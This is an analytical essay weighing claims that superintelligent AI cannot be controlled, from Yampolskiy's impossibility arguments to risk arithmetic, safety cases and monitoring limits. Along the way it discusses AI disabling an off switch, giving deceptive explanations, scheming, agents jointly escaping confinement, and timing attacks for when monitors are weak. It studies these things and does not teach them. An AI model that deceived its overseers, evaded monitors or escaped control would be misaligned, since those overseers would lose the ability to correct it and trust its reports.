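Yampolskiy also doubts that anyone can give an AI human values. People disagree about what matters, and an AI's values might change as it learns. Another obstacle is Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theorem that nobody can work out a person's goals from behaviour alone. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. The moves fit both explanations, and choosing the simpler one doesn't solve the problem. Designers therefore have to add assumptions about how behaviour relates to goals, such as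 that chess players usually try to win, but the theorem doesn't rule out an AI learning values this way.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested building AI that is uncertain about what people want. Such an AI would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their decision to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this situation mathematically and acknowledged that an AI with another source of information about people's goals might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Yampolskiy objects more broadly that a machine unsure how to do its job is not under safe control. But uncertainty can make a machine safer if it leads the machine to ask before doing anything drastic.

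### Predicting a smarter agent

The rest of the case for uncontrollability depends on how a superintelligence would differ from the people trying to control it. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that nobody could predict exactly what it would do, even if they knew its goals. Suppose a person could always predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions in any situation, and so would be equally smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can always predict its decisions.

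The proof works if being smarter means making better decisions, but Brcic and Yampolskiy note that it does not state this definition. They also note that it rules out only perfect prediction, and ask how much predictability would be enough.

People can predict a lot about a chess game without knowing which moves an opponent will make. The developers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would choose on each turn, but they knew it would try to win. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without foreseeing a single move. If a computer runs the game and accepts only legal moves, everyone can be sure that neither player will move a rook diagonally.

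As in the chess example, people who know that a superintelligence has good goals can expect a good outcome without foreseeing each step, but if its goals conflict with theirs, they should expect to lose in a way they didn't foresee. To be safe without knowing its goals, they need limits that hold whatever it decides to do, as the rules of chess hold for any player.

Such limits are easier to find in well-understood areas. Contributors to Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment, wrote, for example, that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. They thought limits were much harder to set where human psychology is involved, because people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Even a computer whose only output is a lamp might send persuasive messages in Morse code to someone watching it.

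Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 percent safe because it is unpredictable. This does not follow from the proof, which still allows people to predict reliably that an agent will never do a particular thing. The 2019 paper accepts that people can make some predictions about AIs they design.

Incomprehensibility is a similar limit. Yampolskiy argues that no human could fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. No engineer has every detail of a modern processor in mind either, but engineers can still establish facts about what it does.

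Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a more practical danger, that a dishonest AI could explain a harmful decision in a way that makes it look harmless. An explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves out most of the computation behind a decision, and many such explanations fit the same decision, so the AI could choose among them. The better it understood its listener, the more convincing its choice would be. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's explanations of its own decisions, but people could still check what it does.

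### Limits from other fields

The 2022 article also lists impossibility results from fields including control theory, economics, philosophy and physics. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the LessWrong summary, considered this survey one of the most important parts of the article and thought the summary undersold it. Yampolskiy argues that if controlling a superintelligence requires solving an unsolvable problem, nobody can control one. This argument is valid, but for each result someone has to show that control requires solving the unsolvable problem.

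Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the results they consider relevant to AI into five groups, according to what causes the impossibility:

- *Deduction*: no method can settle every question of a certain kind, as with Rice's theorem.
- *Indistinguishability*: different causes produce the same observations, as when a chess player's moves fit two opposite goals.
- *Induction*: limited experience is consistent with many different predictions about new cases.
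- *Trade-offs*: several desirable properties cannot all hold at once.
- *Intractability*: a solution exists, but finding it would take too much time or memory.

Many of these results rule out only a perfect or fully general solution. In control theory, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For instance, a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modelling every draught.

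A result about trade-offs has a similar gap. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, no voting system can combine their rankings and always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This would be a problem for an AI that had to settle every human disagreement. But one of Arrow's conditions is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put that option higher. Nearly everyone prefers human survival to extinction, so an AI could respect that preference without solving Arrow's problem.

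Russell and others object that researchers can design a safe AI despite Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy replies that most AI researchers are not trying to. A leading machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people, and its safety workshop 100, so about 1 percent of researchers work on safety. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as other researchers, there would be at most a 9 percent chance that the first AGI was designed for safety.

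This estimate treats the first AGI as the work of a randomly chosen researcher, but a company that builds one may employ specialists in both capability and safety. Even if the estimate were right, it would show only that people are unlikely to build a controllable AGI, while the article was meant to show that they cannot.

Yampolskiy quotes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. When a proof shows that one class of methods cannot solve a problem, Lipton advises researchers to look at methods outside that class and to check whether the class covers every possible approach. Yampolskiy does not do this for most of the results he surveys, so a long list of them does not rule out every design.

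### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle, and places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it is. *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (Yampolskiy, 2024) collects the arguments in separate chapters on unpredictability, incomprehensibility, unverifiability and uncontrollability. The publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, presents the lack of proof as a reason not to develop AI.

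This is a reasonable rule for companies. Regulators require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe, rather than leaving patients to show that it is dangerous. But the lack of a proof that superintelligence can be controlled is weak evidence that control is impossible. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is, unless they lead to a proof of impossibility. He adds that such a proof would be valuable because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI.

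A claim of impossibility also carries a burden of proof. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, writes that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky adds that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice and wish they were nicer.

Mathematicians sometimes prove claims this broad, as Turing did when he showed that no program can determine whether every program halts. Yudkowsky's point therefore doesn't refute the impossibility claim, but it does mean that failing to find a safe design is not enough to prove that none can exist. Yampolskiy accepts this standard and aims for a proof, but neither the "Disobey!" paradox nor the unpredictability proof establishes that safe design is impossible.

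Kind humans are only a partial counterexample. They show that benevolent minds exist, but not that benevolence would survive superhuman power or that engineers could build it into a machine. Even a friendly superintelligence might not refute Yampolskiy's thesis. If people could not overrule it, they would be safe but not in control. Yudkowsky's point does not imply optimism either, since he thought the most likely outcome was that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time.

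Yampolskiy's most persuasive argument is less formal. There seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. People could build a second superintelligence to control the first, but would then need something to control the second. The researcher Tobias Baumann, another of the optimists whom Yampolskiy quotes, replied that AI differs from people and companies because designers can choose its goals and internal structure. Baumann put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at 90 percent, or 80 percent after allowing for other people's pessimism. But he conceded that a more controllable design may perform worse, which limits designers' freedom. Yampolskiy is right that such estimates are opinions, but the belief that the more intelligent agent must eventually win is also an opinion, because it extends experience with humans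 and animals to machines whose goals people may be able to choose.

### Ellen's argument from machine evolution

In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen (2023), who co-wrote the LessWrong summary, presents a separate argument by the systems theorist Forrest Landry that does not depend on the AI's goals or on the orders people give it. It concerns machinery that can maintain itself without human help. Its parts wear out, so the machinery must keep making new ones. Some parts will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help more parts like them exist, and those parts will become more common. Over time, this selection would make the Earth more suitable for machines.

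According to Ellen, that would make it deadly for humans. For instance, producing silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips run best in extreme cold, but people need to stay near room temperature. An AGI could try to detect and correct the harmful changes, but Ellen argues that it could track only a small fraction of its parts' effects on the world. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

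One commenter on the essay found the scenario plausible but not inevitable, because machines could move elsewhere in the solar system or live alongside biological life. Ellen replied that a population shaped by selection does not decide to leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia decides to move to another island. The commenter answered that designers might give an AI a resistance to harmful behaviour robust enough to last over geological timescales.

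Ellen's best reply is that a system for removing harmful parts would leave behind the ones it could not detect, and these would spread. This is a good reason not to trust a fixed set of checks for centuries. But an AGI might improve its checks, and the outcome would depend on whether it did so faster than undetected harms accumulated. Ellen gives no measurements that would show which would be faster. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a field of research for verifying the premises and logic of such arguments.

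The commenter concluded that Ellen had at best shown the control problem to be unsolvable in practice, not in principle. Ellen answered that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

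## Whether imperfect safety is worth having

Yampolskiy concludes in his 2022 article on controllability that people can at best make AI safer, and that AI which is "not 100% safe" is not safe enough when human extinction is at stake. For such risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". In an earlier survey, he and Sotala had recommended partial measures such as confinement, but warned that these could give researchers a false sense of security.

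Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that a superintelligence's safety mechanisms would have to stop every attack, because a single failure might be impossible to recover from. Cybersecurity experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks, since a company can usually repair the damage from a data breach. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought that stopping every attack was impossible, because every security system eventually fails.

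The 2022 article ends more mildly. Yampolskiy suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans on some types of AI, and combining many narrow AIs instead of building one general system. He also tells safety researchers not to give up, because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, "which is a lot better than doing nothing". This advice contradicts the earlier passage if "no such thing as partial safety" means that partial safety is worthless. The two are consistent if he means that no achievable level of safety would justify building a superintelligence, although a safer one would still be better.

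Yampolskiy's later public statements oppose building superintelligence more firmly. Holistic News reported his 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* under the title *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity*. In June 2026, in *Roman Yampolskiy*, an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, he asked for a pause in developing the most advanced models until someone solves the control problem, which would become a permanent ban if the problem proved unsolvable. By September he was saying on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), that a pause was not enough and the ban had to be permanent. The June proposal is easier to defend because it would let developers resume if someone showed how to control a superintelligence. A permanent ban on these grounds relies on control being impossible, which Yampolskiy has not proved.

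In the September interview, Yampolskiy said that current safeguards make AI "safer, not safe" and buy time. He wants companies to train narrow systems for specific jobs, such as predicting how proteins fold. He also explained his much-quoted 99 percent chance of extinction, which expresses his belief that a controlled superintelligence is impossible to build, like a perpetual motion machine, rather than a calculated probability. But engineers can still build engines that waste less fuel, even though perpetual motion is impossible. In giving the figure, he also treats losing control as equivalent to extinction, although the 2022 article distinguished the two.

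In 2017, Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote about outcomes that might be worse than extinction, in which a superintelligence causes suffering on an astronomical scale. They suggested that some safeguards might help specifically against these outcomes. Such a safeguard would be worth having even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

When the interviewer in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* asked how likely superintelligence was to destroy civilisation, Yampolskiy first asked, "What's the timeframe?" A small risk that people take every year becomes a large one over a long enough period. If the yearly risks *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are independent, the chance of surviving *n* years is

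(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ).

With a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. Over longer periods the chance falls towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 percent, even though the risk never reaches zero.

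The difference lies in the sum of the yearly risks. Each factor 1 − *r* is at most *e*^(−*r*), so the chance of survival is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the risks, which falls to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite and every yearly risk is below one, the chance of surviving for ever stays above zero. In the halving example, the risks add up to only 2 percent.

A catastrophe can be certain to happen eventually even if the risk falls every year. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so a catastrophe will eventually happen. Yet humanity would have a 93 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and an 87 percent chance of surviving a million, and its chance of survival would stay above 50 percent for more than 10^29 years. The certainty of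 eventual failure is therefore not always a reason to act differently now.

Partial safety also matters when the risk is the same every year. Cutting the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent raises the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 37 to 61 percent and doubles the average time before a catastrophe.

These results assume that the yearly risks are independent, which may be wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI's designers gave it the right goals. If they did, it is harmless, and if they didn't, it has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The risk in the first year is again 0.1 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 57 percent instead of 37 percent, and it never falls below 50 percent. Each safe year makes it a little more likely that the designers succeeded. But that inference would fail if a hostile AI were behaving well until it was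 strong enough to attack.

Most mistakes are harmless, so a machine could fail to meet Yampolskiy's demand in the September interview that it never make "one mistake" without causing a catastrophe. If AI systems made a million serious errors a year and one in a billion led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be 0.1 percent. People could lower that risk by preventing errors or by stopping them from escalating. Stopping escalation would be much less useful against a superintelligence that deliberately exploited every error.

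Recovery is possible after at least some failures. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification about an incident in which thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to break out of confinement. People took an alarming number of months to notice, but the escape was not a catastrophe. In his 2022 article, Yampolskiy accepts that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems. He demands perfection for a superintelligence strong enough to prevent a second attempt. Whether people could still respond by then depends partly on the precautions they had taken.

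### The climber who must fall

If failure is certain, safety work might even do harm. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), compare AI to a rock climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean she dies instead of breaking an ankle.

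Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

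It follows that people should not do AI safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't allow scalpels to become more dangerous.

They consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. It is not enough for them to expect fewer disasters, because a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI more time to become powerful. They have to argue that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons:

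- Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch. They call this "bottlenecking".
- Near-perfect safety requires precision, while random use of great power is enough to do damage. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. This is the "perfection barrier".
- If AI improves both safety and the capacity for harm, the balance between them will fluctuate. Superman may usually be stronger than Lex Luthor, but Luthor needs only one moment of superiority to cause a disaster. This is "equilibrium fluctuation".

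These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make the first premise certain. The halving example shows that safeguards can remain imperfect forever without failure being inevitable. A safe outcome isn't always hard to achieve, either, because an AI that stays switched off is safe, though useless.

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues agree that ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, can be valuable. They object that mitigation against the worst failures faces the same three obstacles. It may also change when failures happen, and a wider spread of dates can increase the expected damage even if the average date stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, for example, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to happen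 in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

This objection is weaker if damage has a maximum. If 100 units represents extinction, a failure in year 15 also does 100 units of damage, and the average falls to 62.5. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. They reply that the damage from AI might have no maximum, because AI could torture people instead of killing them. They also concede that some measures reduce both the chance of a fall and its severity. Handles fixed to the rock would make climbing easier and give the climber something to grab as she fell, so using them "could be a great idea".

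Holists object to judging safety work by the first failure alone. In one example from the paper, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. The second premise is false here, because the first disaster is worse but the overall outcome is better. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be so sure of the later disasters with AI, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They accept that such cases need careful consideration.

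Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope about benefits too speculative to gamble on. They answer the hope about learning by arguing that if safety work makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But this treats the climbs as separate, and people who learn from one fall will prepare differently for the next climb. Learning could also support Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion, if a small early failure taught people enough to prevent a large one. Yampolskiy was disappointed that the agents' escape had not scared developers into stopping, but he mentioned a letter in which perhaps 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to make a slowdown possible.

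The weakest part of the climber analogy is its assumption that the climb must continue. Someone could persuade her to come down, and safeguards might allow enough time for that. Cappelen and colleagues note that people may choose not to build extremely powerful AI, and they list this among the replies that need more work. They also mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is a reason to be suspicious of safeguards that mainly help companies release more powerful systems, but a much weaker reason to oppose warning systems that help people recognize when to stop.

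### Whether to build, and what to do if someone does

A safeguard can be far too weak to justify building a superintelligence and still be well worth having if someone builds one anyway. Suppose that a superintelligence would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a safeguard would lower this to 15 percent. Hardly anyone would accept a 15 percent chance of extinction in return for new technology. But if a company were going to build the system regardless, the safeguard would save more than 400 million lives on average, out of a world population of over 8 billion.

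The value of a safeguard depends partly on how people respond to it, because it may encourage them to build the system. If the chance that someone builds the system without the safeguard is 50 percent, the total risk is 50 percent of 20 percent, or 10 percent. A safeguard that cuts the 20 percent to 15 percent lowers the total risk only if the chance of building stays below two-thirds. Above that, false confidence adds more risk than the safeguard removes. This part of the climber argument still holds when failure is not certain.

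Haider argues that complete containment is impossible, and recommends accepting a small error rate and spending resources on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour, with people supervising the AI while it runs. This is sensible advice for anyone who already has such a system, but it doesn't settle whether to build one, because nobody has shown that the error rate would be small. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), answers that question by calling for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. It grants that other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level".

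The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence sets conditions for ending it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people signed that year. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it.

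The statement would let scientists agree that a system was safe in the sense that a bridge is safe, without a proof or zero risk. If Yampolskiy is right, an informed consensus of this kind will never form and the prohibition will be permanent. If he is wrong, scientists would reach that consensus through safety research, so people can sign the statement and still work on imperfect safeguards.

Some politicians want to go further. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban it.

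### How much risk to tolerate

Anyone who accepts imperfect safety has to decide how much risk is too much. Regulators of other dangerous industries sometimes set a numerical limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public. That limit would be lenient for extinction, which would kill everyone at once and leave no future generations. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

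AI developers have mostly used thresholds for what a system can do, instead of for the probability that it causes harm. They can explain why a system is safe enough in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four kinds of argument that such a case can use:

- *Inability*: the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm.
- *Control*: other measures would prevent it from causing serious harm.
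- *Trustworthiness*: it could cause serious harm but reliably doesn't.
- *Deference*: other AI systems have verified that it won't.

In early safety cases, developers will probably rely on the argument that a system is too weak to do harm, which they can support by showing that it stays below certain capability thresholds. Nobody could plausibly argue this about a superintelligence.

It is hard to show even that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case's main claim was broader than its argument and evidence supported. The reviewers also objected that a model that understood its own situation could cause severe harm even if it was bad at hiding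 what it did. They recommended revising the argument so that it did not rely on the model lacking just one of these abilities.

A safety case can also help people decide whether to continue a project. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial case for a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp. The case was written for managers deciding whether to fund more work, so it sets out which controls and evidence RobotCorp would need before it could argue that the agent is safe to deploy.

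Suppose a regulator adopted the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for catastrophes caused by an AI, and its developer relied on control to meet it. The developer might estimate that the AI has a 10 percent chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, that monitors would miss 1 attempt in 100, and that later defences would fail to stop 1 in 10 of those. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the monitors actually missed 1 attempt in 10, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, and humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall from 90 to 37 percent. The AI might also choose moments when both defences were weak, and then multiplying the failure rates would understate the risk.

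Developers don't yet know such failure rates well enough to rely on them. *Technical primer* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. Some of the most useful techniques may become less effective as AI develops. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Overseers often look for problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

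Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms inside neural networks, but it now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are still worth running because they can catch problems that other monitors miss, but a developer could not use them to show that the risk from a superintelligence was below 1 in 10,000 a year.
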